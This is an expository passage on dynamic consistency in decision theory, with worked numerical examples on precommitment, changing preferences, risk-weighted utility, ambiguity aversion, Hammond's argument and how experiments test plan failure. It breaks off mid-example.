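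Foresight helps the potential addict, but it can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose Omar, still multiplying every later reward by 0.6, has a third option, a reward of 7 on day 1. If he is naive, on day 1 he compares the 7 with the 0.6 × 15 = 9 he expects from waiting until day 3. He waits, then changes his mind on day 2 and takes the 10. If he is sophisticated, he knows on day 1 that he would take the 10 on day 2, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6 and he takes the 7. If he is resolute, he sticks to his plan and gets the 15. On day 0 he would have valued the 7 at 4.2 and the 10 at 6, so by his earlier preferences he does worse if he is sophisticated than if he is naive.

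The Siniscalchi article on ambiguity points out that nobody can observe such predictions directly, but that an agent's choices between decision problems can reveal them. Suppose that on day 0, with the day-1 reward no longer on offer, Omar can pick one of three tickets. The first pays 15 on day 3, the second pays 10 on day 2, and the third lets him choose between those two rewards on day 2. A sophisticated Omar values the third ticket at 6, the same as the second, and prefers the first, which is worth 9. The option to wait has no value to him because he knows he would not use it. A naive Omar values the third ticket at 9 because he expects to wait, and so does a resolute Omar, who really will wait. The tickets therefore identify a sophisticated planner, but telling a naive planner from a resolute one requires seeing what he does on day 2.

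### What precommitment is worth, and to whom

The ticket that pays only on day 3 is a form of precommitment because it removes the option that would lead Omar to abandon his plan. If he is sophisticated, precommitment raises the value of his position on day 0 from 6 to 9, so he would pay up to 3 for it then. If the fee came out of the larger reward instead, he would give up as much as 5 of the 15, because 0.6 × (15 − 5) = 6. On day 2 the ticket has a negative value because it leaves him with a prospect worth 9 when he could have had 10, and he would pay up to 1 to escape from it. For the potential addict, a guarantee that she will stop is worth 10 − 6 = 4 before she starts and 4 − 10 = −6 afterwards.

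A penalty can be enough to keep Omar waiting, even if the smaller reward is still available. If he must pay a fine as soon as he takes that reward, any fine over 1 will keep him waiting. If he pays it a day later, he discounts the fine as well, so it has to exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the fine works, he never pays it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar retirement scheme, in which deductions begin in a month, early withdrawals incur a charge, and leaving requires a month's notice. A person who hates breaking promises can get the same effect by making one to a friend. When a penalty would not be enough, physical restraint may be, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them.

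Strotz's examples of precommitment were Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid poor interest but kept people from spending, and his own choice to have nine months' salary paid over twelve. He thought people would naturally regret these arrangements later, since anyone who wouldn't had no need of them. Wanting to escape such an arrangement therefore does not show that it was a mistake.

According to Strotz, people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and want to keep their options open. Suppose that, with probability q, Omar will face a bill on day 2 so urgent that the 10 would be worth 30 to him. If he remains free to choose, his position on day 0 is worth 18q + 6(1 − q), or 6 + 12q. If he has committed himself to the larger reward, it is worth 9. He should therefore remain free if q is more than a quarter. A commitment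 with an exception for urgent bills would be better still, provided that he could not make up such a bill on day 2.

### Plans for a second gamble

Omar can calculate how his preferences will change. Psychologists have run experiments to study what happens when people plan a risky choice and then make it. In *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, Barkan and Busemeyer gave participants two gambles in a row, the first of which was obligatory. Before playing it, participants said whether they would take the second gamble if they won the first, and whether they would if they lost. They then played the first gamble, saw the result, and made a final choice about the second. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* explains that in experiments of this type, an expected-utility maximiser with stable preferences would make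 the same choice both times, because the plan already covered both results.

Many participants did not follow their plans. Barkan, Danziger and colleagues summarise the pattern in *Framing reference points*. After a gain they had anticipated, people turn down a second gamble they had planned to accept, and after an anticipated loss, they accept one they had planned to turn down.

One explanation is that people plan as if the second gamble stood alone, but add the result of the first when they choose. Suppose the second gamble offers an even chance of winning 100 points or losing 75, and a participant values a gain by its square root and a loss by minus the square root of its size. On its own, the gamble is worth (10 − 8.66)/2 = 0.67, which is better than the 0 from not playing, so she plans to accept. Then she wins 100 points in the first gamble. Counting from where she started, she can keep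 the 100, which is worth 10, or play on and finish with either 200 or 25, which is worth (14.14 + 5)/2 = 9.57, so she stops. She used the same square-root rule both times but changed the reference point from which she counts gains and losses.

Her preference may have changed, or she may have forecast it badly. If the outcomes are her total winnings, she has gone from preferring the gamble between 200 and 25 to preferring a certain 100, with the same information. By the test used for Ines, that is a changed preference. But she may have meant her plan only as a prediction of what she would later feel like doing, and predicted wrongly. Barkan and colleagues describe the inconsistency as a prediction bias, which fits the second account.

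One could distinguish a mistaken forecast from a conflict between her present and later preferences by telling her at the planning stage, "Once you have won, you won't want to play again." If she then changes her plan, her first plan rested on a mistaken forecast. If she keeps the plan and asks for a way to bind herself to it, she and her later self want different things. We can't learn which she would do just by comparing her planned and final choices.

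A later experiment, *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, also interprets the difference between plans and final choices as misprediction. Its figures suggest that the effect of a gain may be small. Thirteen of its gambles had expected values between 10 and 50 points, and three had an expected value of −10. Participants accepted about 62 per cent of second gambles when choosing for themselves, compared with 56 per cent for a friend and 57 per cent for another person. When planning for themselves, they expected to accept 63 per cent after a gain, and their later choices differed only slightly from that plan.

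Some investors seem to know that they will not follow their plans. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) used brokerage data and experiments to compare people's plans with their later choices. People typically took on risk planning to continue after gains and stop after losses, but then sold early when ahead and kept going when behind. More people accepted the risk when the researchers offered to commit them to their original strategy. Someone who had merely mispredicted what she would want would have no reason to value this offer, so the increase is some evidence that at least the people it persuaded foresaw a conflict between their plans and their later choices.

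Changed beliefs could also play a part if people think a win is due after a loss. *Gambling for redemption* tested this in three experiments that gave people identical prospects after a fortunate or an unfortunate event. People gambled more often after the unfortunate one. According to the paper's models, most individuals did so to make up for the bad luck, not because they misjudged the odds or because their reference point had shifted. But people who choose differently after good and bad luck are not necessarily abandoning a plan, since they could have planned to gamble only after a loss.

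### Changes that the agent cannot foresee

The participants in these experiments could have learned from a few rounds of practice how a loss would affect them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that can't be practiced. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. She imagines an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says that it is wonderful, but they now judge it as vampires. She also gives the real example of having a first child.

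Such a choice is difficult for a sophisticated planner, but predicting her own conduct may be the easier part. If nearly every parent she asks would refuse to go back, she can predict with some confidence that she would too, even without knowing how being a parent feels. The potential addict can likewise learn from other people's histories that she will not stop. The harder part is assigning a utility to the outcome at the end of the branch. She cannot base it on her present preferences if she cannot grasp what she would be getting, and she does not yet have the preferences she would have afterwards.

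A decision theorist can reply by treating the agent's future preferences as one more uncertainty. Suppose remaining childless is worth 8 to her, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she will come to value parenthood at 12 and a 30 per cent chance that she will value it at 2. The expected value of having a child is then 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9, which is higher than 8. She can base the probabilities on what other parents report. Paul objects that this makes such a personal decision depend on statistics about strangers and leaves out the agent's own view of what her life would be like. Paul suggests that people can instead choose or decline such an experience according to whether they want to discover who they would become.

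Paul's objection is stronger against the 12 and the 2 than against the 70 per cent. A survey can show how many parents are glad of their choice, but to use the result in this calculation, the planner must also accept that their gladness should count for her now. She would face this problem even if she could foresee the change perfectly.

### Which preferences should count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to be careful about judging a choice by whether the agent will regret it. The answer can depend on when we ask, because many people care more about future pleasures than past ones. Massimo, for example, can have a long massage early in the week or a shorter one later. If he takes the long one, there will be a day when it is over and the shorter one would still have been ahead of him, and on that day he will wish he had waited. By the following week, when both dates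 are in the past, he may again be glad he chose the longer massage.

Strotz thought that the usual economic advice to respect the consumer's own preferences has no meaning when those preferences change, because the person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compares the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Each head of the family wants to divide the money in his own way, so asking what the family wants does not settle how to divide it. He may also give his favourites more now because he knows that his successor will not. Siniscalchi objects to treating one person as many, and shows that a theory of sophisticated planning can avoid this by using only the person's initial preferences. That gives a simpler account of how such a planner behaves, but it does not establish that those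 preferences have more authority than later ones.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that the agent should give weight to the preferences of her past, present and future selves. She takes a weighted average of the utilities these selves assign to each possible outcome, then maximises the expected value of that average. The potential addict has one self before the second decision point and one after it. If she abstains, her preferences never change, so abstaining is worth 6 to both selves. With equal weights, moderate use is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7, abstaining 6 and addiction (0 + 10)/2 = 5, so she should use the drug moderately. If she still gives both selves equal weight after she has started, she will still prefer moderate use to addiction, by 7 to 5, and her plan will pass the check.

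This stability depends on each self keeping the same weight over time. Suppose instead that the agent always gives a weight of 0.7 to her current self and 0.3 to the other. Before starting, moderate use is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and addiction 3. Afterwards, moderate use is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and addiction 7. Her plan fails because her weights depend on how close a self is to the present, which is much the same reason that Omar's fails. Yet it seems natural to give one's present self extra weight, and Pettigrew does not require the weights to be equal.

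Using fixed weights also requires a way to choose them. If the later self has more than five eighths of the weight, addiction becomes the best of the three outcomes. An addict may want the drug for thirty years, while the person who decided to try it wanted to stop in time for only one evening. If every year counted equally, the addict would easily outweigh her. A critic can reply that a preference the drug produced should not count in favour of taking it. But many preferences that we respect, such as a parent's love for a child, are also produced by the choices they endorse, so the critic needs some way to tell the cases apart. The average also assumes that a utility of 10 means as much for one self as for the other. Measuring utilities by a single person's gambles does not establish this, and Strotz saw here the familiar difficulty of comparing one person's welfare with another's.

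His own, more limited practical suggestion was to trust people to divide their resources between future dates, and to bind themselves to the result, as long as none of those dates was close. On day 0 Omar gives days 2 and 3 the same weight and has nothing to gain immediately from favouring either, so his preference for the 15 seems fair to enforce. The suggestion helps less with the potential addict, who wants to start tonight.

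## Checking a plan when the agent learns but does not maximise expected utility

The potential addict's plan fails because the drug changes what she wants. A plan can also fail when the agent's tastes stay the same, its memory is perfect, and it learns only what the plan allowed for. This could not happen to Ines because she maximised expected utility, but it can happen to someone who dislikes risk more than that theory permits or who won't put a single probability on an event.

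### Independence and the sure-thing principle

After a positive report, Ines could ignore the negative one she might have had, because whatever two plans have in common cancels out of their expected utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gets this property from a condition on preferences called the independence axiom. If an agent finds A at least as good as B, then for any third prospect C and any probability p, it must also find

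A with probability p, otherwise C

at least as good as

B with probability p, otherwise C.

An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if its ranking is also complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking.

Savage's sure-thing principle does the same work when nobody has supplied the probabilities. Let E be any event, and consider four acts.

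| Act | Outcome if E happens | Outcome if E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Someone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′, because the acts in each pair differ only if E happens, and the difference is the same in both pairs.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred tickets. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100. Many people take the certain $2,400, but prefer the chance of $2,500 if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. A common defence of this pattern is that the risk of getting nothing matters more to someone who could have had $2,400 for certain.

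### A plan that fails because of an attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), on which people with these preferences can be rational. She adds a risk function r to the usual probabilities and utilities. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The value of a gamble is

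u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an even chance counts for only a quarter of its size.

Suppose Clara has this second risk function. A charity is about to draw one of a hundred balls, numbered 1 to 100. If the number is 12 or higher, Clara wins a weekend away, which is worth 1 to her. If it is 11 or lower, the organisers will tell her so, without giving the number, and let her choose between the same weekend and a gamble. The gamble gives her a fortnight away, worth 2, if the number is between 2 and 11, and nothing, worth 0, if it is 1.

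Before the draw, planning to take the weekend is worth 1, because she gets it whatever happens. Planning to gamble gives her a 0.99 chance of at least a weekend and a 0.1 chance of a fortnight, which is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so she plans to take the weekend. Then the organisers announce that the number is 11 or lower. The gamble now offers a 10/11 chance of the fortnight, so it is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.653.

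| | Value before the draw | Value after "11 or lower" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the weekend | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble on the fortnight | 0.9901 | 1.653 |

Her plan fails the check. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would have planned from the beginning to gamble, for an expected utility of 1.09, and would still want to gamble after the announcement.

Compared with the weekend, the gamble leaves Clara 1 worse off on one ball and 1 better off on ten others. An expected-utility maximiser weights the loss and the gain one to ten both before and after the announcement, but Clara's weights change. Before the draw, the one bad ball lowers her chance of at least a weekend from certainty to 0.99, a loss of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, while the ten good balls add only 0.1² = 0.01. After the announcement, the loss is about 0.174 and the gain about 0.826. The proof that the best plan passes the check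 required the paths that miss a decision point to cancel out. They don't cancel for Clara, because the 89 balls that never lead to a choice affect how much ball 1 matters to her.

Clara's tastes have not changed, by the test used for Hanna's knee. If the organisers had told her at breakfast that the number would be 11 or lower, she would have wanted the gamble then. So information explains her change of mind, but her plan already included an instruction for this information and, unlike Hanna in the rain, she no longer wants to follow it.

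A defender of expected utility could reply that Clara's utilities omit regret. Perhaps she would so regret turning down a certain weekend and then winning nothing that this outcome is worth −d to her, not 0. Then an expected-utility maximiser plans to take the weekend if 0.89 + 0.2 − 0.01d is less than 1, which means d is above 9. After the announcement, she compares 20/11 − d/11 with 1, and the threshold is again 9. An agent with enough regret can therefore choose the weekend at both times without breaking any axiom. The encyclopedia's objection is that we could excuse any violation by describing the outcomes more finely. The reply also doesn't apply to Clara if her utilities already include everything she cares about in each outcome.

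### A plan that fails because of ambiguity

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with ninety balls, thirty of them red and the other sixty black or yellow in a proportion that nobody reveals. Decision theorists use the word ambiguity for uncertainty like this, which an agent may not want to represent by a single probability for each event. Felix works with every probability that fits what he knows. Red has probability 1/3, and black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. He judges each option by the worst of these, a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989:

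value of f = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) u(f(s)),

where C is the set of admissible probabilities.

Someone draws a ball and will tell Felix only whether it is yellow. If it is, he gets a prize worth 1 whatever he has planned. If it is not, he bets on red or black for the same prize. If he plans to bet on red, he wins on red or yellow, and in the worst case there are no yellow balls, so the plan is worth 1/3. If he plans to bet on black, he wins on black or yellow, which make up two thirds of the urn however they are divided. That plan is worth 2/3, so he chooses it.

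When he hears "not yellow", he updates each admissible probability by Bayes's rule. The probability of red could now be anything from 1/3, if the other sixty balls are all black, to 1, if they are all yellow. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. He judges each bet by its worst case, so red is worth 1/3 and black is worth nothing, and he wants to bet on red.

| | Before, if yellow pays 1 | Before, if yellow pays 0 | After "not yellow" |
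|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The prize on yellow protected the bet on black against a shortage of black balls, because fewer black balls meant equally many more yellow ones, which paid the same. The report removes this protection. If yellow had paid nothing, the bet on black would have had no protection to lose, and his plan to bet on red would have passed the check.

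The plan fails even if Felix gives the worst case only slightly more weight than the best. Suppose he values each option at a weighted average of its worst and best values, with weight α on the worst. Betting on black or yellow is still worth 2/3, and betting on red or yellow is worth α/3 + (1 − α), which is less than 2/3 whenever α is over 1/2. So he plans to bet on black or yellow. But after he learns "not yellow", red is worth 1/3 more than black for every α, so he then prefers to bet on red.

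A different way of updating doesn't solve the problem either. Felix could keep only the probabilities that made the report most likely, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993. "Not yellow" was most likely if the urn contains no yellow balls, in which case black has probability 2/3 and red 1/3. He would then prefer to bet on black, as planned. But if yellow had paid nothing, he would have planned to bet on red, and he would now prefer black instead. Any updating rule that ignores what yellow would have paid must give Felix the same preference in both versions, so it can agree with only one of his two plans.

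### Paying not to know

If Clara is a sophisticated planner, who predicts her own later choices, she knows that she will gamble once she hears "11 or lower", so waiting for the announcement is worth 0.9901 to her now. If she could make a binding choice before the draw, she would choose the weekend, which is worth 1. She would therefore give up as much as 0.0099 to avoid hearing the announcement before she chooses, though she would not mind hearing it afterwards. Betting in advance is worth 2/3 to Felix and waiting is worth 1/3, so he would give up as much as a third of the prize to bet in advance. Good's theorem, that free information cannot lower expected utility, does not apply to either of them.

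Siniscalchi treats this as a trade-off between information and commitment. An agent that learns and can commit has more plans to choose from than one that learns nothing, and is at least as well off. An agent that learns but can't commit has only the plan it will actually follow. It may not have been able to follow that plan without the information, so learning doesn't simply give it more options.

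His own example has the same structure as a friend's tip. A prize is in one of two crates, and a friend who has looked will name one of them. Felix is certain that the friend has a 0.9 chance of being right, but he has almost no idea which crate to favour. His admissible probabilities range from a 0.9 chance that the prize is on the left and the friend says "left" to a 0.9 chance that the prize is on the right and the friend says "right". Across this whole range, each of the friend's two possible mistakes has a probability of 0.05.

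Without the tip, either crate is worth 0.05 to Felix in the worst case. A plan to follow the tip is worth 0.9. But if the friend says "left", the worst case for the left crate is 0, because at the second extreme the friend says "left" only by mistake. The worst case for the right crate is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, so Felix bets on the right. Likewise, if the friend says "right", he bets on the left. Viewed from the start, doing the opposite of what the friend says is worth 0.1. This is 0.05 more than betting without the tip, so the tip is still worth having, but a machine that placed the bet according to the tip would be worth another 0.8 to him.

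This seems to me a harder case to defend than Clara's.

A tip in either direction would lead Felix to bet against a source he considers 90 per cent reliable. One could blame updating each admissible probability separately, or the worst-case rule itself, which the encyclopedia calls "arguably much too cautious".

Buchak accepts that an agent with her kind of risk function may pay to avoid free evidence, and defends this behaviour by distinguishing epistemic from practical rationality. Evidence improves Clara's beliefs, so she has an epistemic reason to want it. Whether she should collect it before acting is a practical question, and by her present attitude to risk, the gamble she would then take has a slightly worse spread of outcomes than the weekend. Philosophers who think the point of good beliefs is to guide action will resist this distinction.

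### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Peter Hammond turned cases of this kind into a general argument in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), which places two main conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. The agent must be consistent in subtrees, meaning that at each decision point it does what it would do if the tree began there. It must also be consequentialist, meaning that the consequences it chooses depend only on which consequences are available, not on the structure of the tree.

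Clara cannot satisfy both consistency in subtrees and consequentialism. In a second version of her draw, numbers 12 and higher pay nothing. The part of the tree that follows "11 or lower" is the same as in the original, so consistency in subtrees requires her to make the same choice there in both versions. Choosing in advance offers her the same consequences as choosing after the announcement, so consequentialism requires her to end up with the same ones either way. Together, the two conditions require her advance choices in the two versions to match. But in the original she prefers the weekend, by 1 to 0.9901, while in the second version she prefers the gamble, because planning to gamble is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and planning to take the weekend is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.

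Extending this reasoning to all decision trees yields a preference ordering that satisfies independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. If that ordering is also continuous, the agent must maximise expected utility.

The derivation depends entirely on the two conditions. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes consequentialism as the assumption that a person evaluates an act solely by its possible consequences. Clara already does that, since she cares only about the prizes, but Hammond's condition requires more. A sophisticated Clara ends up with the gamble if she chooses late and the weekend if she chooses early. She would explain this as a difference in what she can bring about, because choosing late takes away her ability to secure the weekend.

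Hammond's supporters can answer that her own preferences rule out the better plan. She ends up with a plan that she ranks below another, and she would have got the better one if she had been disposed to choose differently later. This loss is real, but its size varies greatly. It is 0.0099 for Clara and 0.8 for Felix with the crates. The two sides disagree about whether any such loss makes a set of preferences irrational or is just a consequence of the attitudes to risk that some people have.

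### Counting the risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) gives up consistency in subtrees. He argues that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility has no reason to evaluate each decision point as if the tree began there, because the value of one outcome depends on the others that might have happened. Ignoring the branches that did not occur would apply the sure-thing principle to an agent that rejects it.

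In his best-known illustration, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. Although the risk that Benjamin bore is over, it still makes the outcome fair.

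Under this proposal, Clara should keep valuing her options as parts of the whole draw. After the announcement she still compares 1 with 0.9901 and takes the weekend. A resolute planner would do the same, but against a preference for the gamble, which Machina's agent does not have. Clara's plan passes its check, and she has no need to bind herself and no reason to avoid the announcement.

The drawback is that her past affects what she should do in a way that can look arbitrary. Suppose two people with Clara's utilities and risk function each face the same eleven balls, but the other 89 balls would have won the first person a weekend and the second nothing. On Machina's view the first should take the weekend and the second should gamble, though both now have the same prospects. The mother's case supports him because everyone recognises that fairness makes the lost chance matter. But for that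 reason one can describe "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat", and an expected-utility maximiser may then refuse to toss again. It is less clear why the 89 balls should matter to Clara.

Her history also has no obvious starting point. If the risk in this draw still counts, then perhaps the risks she took last year should count too, along with every gamble before that. Machina's agent needs some way to decide where a decision problem begins, or she has to remember all her past gambles.

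*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) cites a similar proposal for ambiguity, an updating rule by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff that preserves a form of consistency by letting the agent's updated beliefs depend on more than the report. For instance, Felix could stay with black after "not yellow" by setting aside every composition with fewer than thirty black balls. Black would then be worth at least 1/2 and red at least 1/3. But if yellow had paid nothing, he would have planned to bet on red and would have to keep those compositions, so his beliefs about the urn would depend on a prize he can no longer win.

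### Planning around the change

A consistent planner in Strotz's sense keeps her preferences as they are and picks the best plan that she will actually follow. Siniscalchi illustrates this by giving Felix a safe action, available only before the draw, that pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black and the usual yellow prize if it is yellow. When yellow pays 1, the safe action is worth 1/2 to Felix in the worst case. He would most like to commit to black, which is worth 2/3, but he knows that if he waits he will bet on red, which is worth 1/3, so he takes the safe action. When yellow pays nothing, the safe action is worth only 1/6, so he waits and bets on red.

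With consistent planning, Felix behaves predictably and never starts a plan he will abandon. But the best plan still fails the check, and he gets 1/2, whereas an agent who could commit would get 2/3. His preferences before the report also still conflict with his preferences after it.

Omar's tickets showed how choices made at the start can reveal such a planner. Siniscalchi uses a pruning axiom for this. If Felix will strictly prefer red to black after the report, he must be indifferent now to losing the option to bet on black, even though he would pay to have the option to bet on red removed.

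Even if Felix will consider red and black tied after the report, he might strictly prefer one of them beforehand. In such cases, Siniscalchi lets the earlier preference decide. He also shows that a stronger pruning axiom that covered ties would bring back a version of the sure-thing principle and rule out the ambiguity-averse preferences he wanted to study. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argues against departures from independence using a test that involves later choices between equally good options. According to the encyclopedia, theories that give up independence alone fail this test, but theories that give up a complete or transitive ranking can pass it. Hammond, McClennen and Rabinowicz have all disputed the test.

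### Restricting the admissible probabilities

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that an agent who uses the worst-case rule should have what they call a rectangular set of probabilities. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of an admissible probability for the reports the agent might hear with an admissible probability for what is true given each report. The worst case for the whole problem then consists of the worst cases at each stage, so the agent can work backwards as Ines did.

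Felix's set is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow", but their product is always 1/3, so when one is 1/3 the other must be 1. To make the set rectangular, he has to add the missing combinations. One of these sets both probabilities to 1/3, which gives red a probability of 1/9. Another sets both to 1, which makes red certain.

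With this larger set, planning to bet on black is worth 0 even when yellow also pays, because Felix now allows that there may be neither black nor yellow balls. Planning to bet on red is worth 1/3, so he plans to bet on red, and he still wants to after learning "not yellow". But he no longer uses the one definite thing he knew, that thirty of the ninety balls are red. If he keeps the probability of red at exactly 1/3, the only rectangular sets available also give black a single probability, which makes him an expected-utility maximiser.

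In discussing Ellsberg's urn, Epstein and Schneider acknowledged that ambiguity may make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. Their restriction is more natural where an agent has separate, vague evidence about each stage and no firm knowledge linking them. It is also convenient because it allows economists to define preferences recursively and solve models by dynamic programming, as Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) explain. They looked for a counterpart in the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent averages over the admissible probabilities and penalises disagreement between them instead of considering only the worst. They found that consistency is possible in fewer cases than one might expect.

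### Which reports the agent expects

Hill argues that the conflict comes from testing agents on trees they do not have in mind. He considers an investor in a company that is testing its only drug. She has good evidence that the drug has a one-third chance of performing regularly, but no idea how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad performance. In the usual argument, she learns whether performance is bad, which makes her problem the same as Felix's, with "bad" in place of "yellow". But nobody has told her that the company will announce this, and it might publish everything or nothing.

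Suppose she thinks it will announce "bad", announce "not bad", or stay silent. If it stays silent, she will have her original preferences, and if it announces "not bad", she will have the opposite ones. In Hill's formulation, dynamic consistency requires her to prefer one bet now if she expects to find it at least as good in every contingency she envisages, and better in some. Here she expects to prefer different bets in different contingencies, so the condition allows her to prefer either bet now. In his worked example, she gives silence a probability of two thirds, has vague probabilities for the two announcements, and has Ellsberg's preferences from the start without inconsistency.

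The obvious reply is to tell her exactly what the company will announce. Hill proves that if an agent is consistent in his sense and envisages only reports that divide up the possibilities, as "bad" and "not bad" do, her set of probabilities must be rectangular for those reports. No such set can produce Ellsberg's preferences, so if she is consistent and has them, she must be expecting something else. An analyst who finds such preferences should check whether the decision tree shows the information the agent expects.

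That inference assumes that she is consistent. Felix knows how many red balls there are, and we can stipulate that he knows he will hear only "yellow" or "not yellow". If he still prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, he is inconsistent by Hill's standard too. Hill has shown that ambiguity aversion and consistency are compatible in general, and that Ellsberg's preferences before the draw are not enough to show that someone is inconsistent. But someone in Felix's exact position still can't combine firm knowledge of red, vagueness about black and a plan that passes the check.

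Hill also denies that such agents turn down free information. He points out that deciding to learn something gives you information about your own future beliefs, and so may change your present ones. An agent should therefore value learning by the beliefs it would have just after agreeing to learn. In his example, an investor already expects to find out whether performance is regular, and the company offers to tell her whether it is bad. She can bet on regular or on good, for a prize worth 1. Deciding now is worth 1/3. If she thinks the offer adds to what she would have learned, she will know everything before she bets, and accepting is worth 5/9. If she thinks it replaces what she would have learned, accepting is worth 2/15 and she should refuse. Hill concludes that consistent agents refuse information only when it has an opportunity cost, because accepting it means giving up other information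 they expected to get.

In the second case, however, the investor's probability for regular performance goes from exactly 1/3 to a range between 2/15 and 4/5, just because she has agreed to hear about something else. That may be reasonable if the 1/3 depended on the report she is giving up, but it is hard to see why agreeing to hear about yellow should make Felix doubt a count of red balls. An expected-utility maximiser, by contrast, can satisfy Reflection without revising her present probability whenever someone offers her a report.

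### Why experiments struggle to isolate the failure

To test whether people's plans fail the way Clara's does, an experimenter has to separate several things that coincide for an expected-utility maximiser. The experimenter could offer the choice between weekend and gamble in four ways.

In a *single draw*, participants choose between two lists of prizes for the hundred balls. In an *advance choice*, they know an announcement is coming and must decide before it. In a *late choice*, they decide after hearing "11 or lower". With *eleven balls only*, they face the same choice as in the late case, but with no earlier draw.

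| How the participant values the options | Single draw | Advance choice | Late choice | Eleven balls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Clara's rule, dropping the branch that did not occur | Weekend | Weekend | Gamble | Gamble |
| Clara's rule, counting risks already borne | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend | Gamble |
| Clara's rule, one stage at a time | Weekend | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

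The participant in the last row first values the gamble at 1.653, as if she had already heard the announcement, and then treats the draw as a 0.11 chance of 1.653 and a 0.89 chance of 1. This comes to 1 + 0.11² × 0.653, or about 1.008, so she plans to gamble and her plan passes. She gives up the assumption, which economists call reduction, that only the overall probabilities of the prizes matter. She values the same prizes with the same probabilities at 0.9901 in a single draw and at 1.008 in two stages.

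The last three rows are identical in the first and last columns. An experiment that compares only those two settings, as tests of independence often do, can show that people depart from expected utility but not that anyone's plan fails. To show that a plan fails, the experimenter must compare the advance choice with the late one.

That comparison has its own difficulties. Only about eleven participants in a hundred would reach the late choice, since for the others the ball is too high. If the experimenter asks everyone what they would do on reaching it, the answers are plans again. Participants have little reason to take the advance choice seriously unless it is binding, but making it binding gives them a means of commitment. A participant who takes the weekend in the late choice may be counting the risks she has borne, as Machina recommends, or resolutely carrying out a plan she no longer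 prefers, and the experimenter can't tell which from her choice. With an urn like Felix's, the experimenter also has to convince participants that they will hear only "yellow" or "not yellow", because by Hill's argument those who suspect otherwise are answering a different question.

The usual way of paying participants can also affect their answers. To encourage careful answers, experimenters often give people several tasks and pay for one at random. An expected-utility maximiser can treat each task as if it were the only one, because the others cancel out. But Clara doesn't maximise expected utility, so if she sees the whole session as one large gamble, the prizes in the other tasks affect her answer to this one, just as the 89 balls did. Giving each participant only one task avoids this problem, but then the experimenter can only compare the proportions in different groups, and never observes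 one person making a plan and abandoning it.

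## Checking a plan when the agent forgets what it knew or did

Clara and Felix remember everything, and their plans fail because of how they judge risk and ambiguity. An expected-utility maximiser with constant tastes can also come to prefer departing from her best plan if she will forget a fact that matters to a later choice. In the problems below, the agent never passes through the same information set twice. The absentminded driver can do so, which raises further difficulties.

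### The red card and the blue card

Greta has volunteered for a memory experiment. The experimenter shows her a card, which is equally likely to be red or blue. She can then stop or go on. If she goes on, she does a long, distracting task that makes her forget the colour, and then presses a left or a right button. She may not write anything down. Her payoffs are as follows.

| Card | Stop | Go on, press left | Go on, press right |
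|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 4 |

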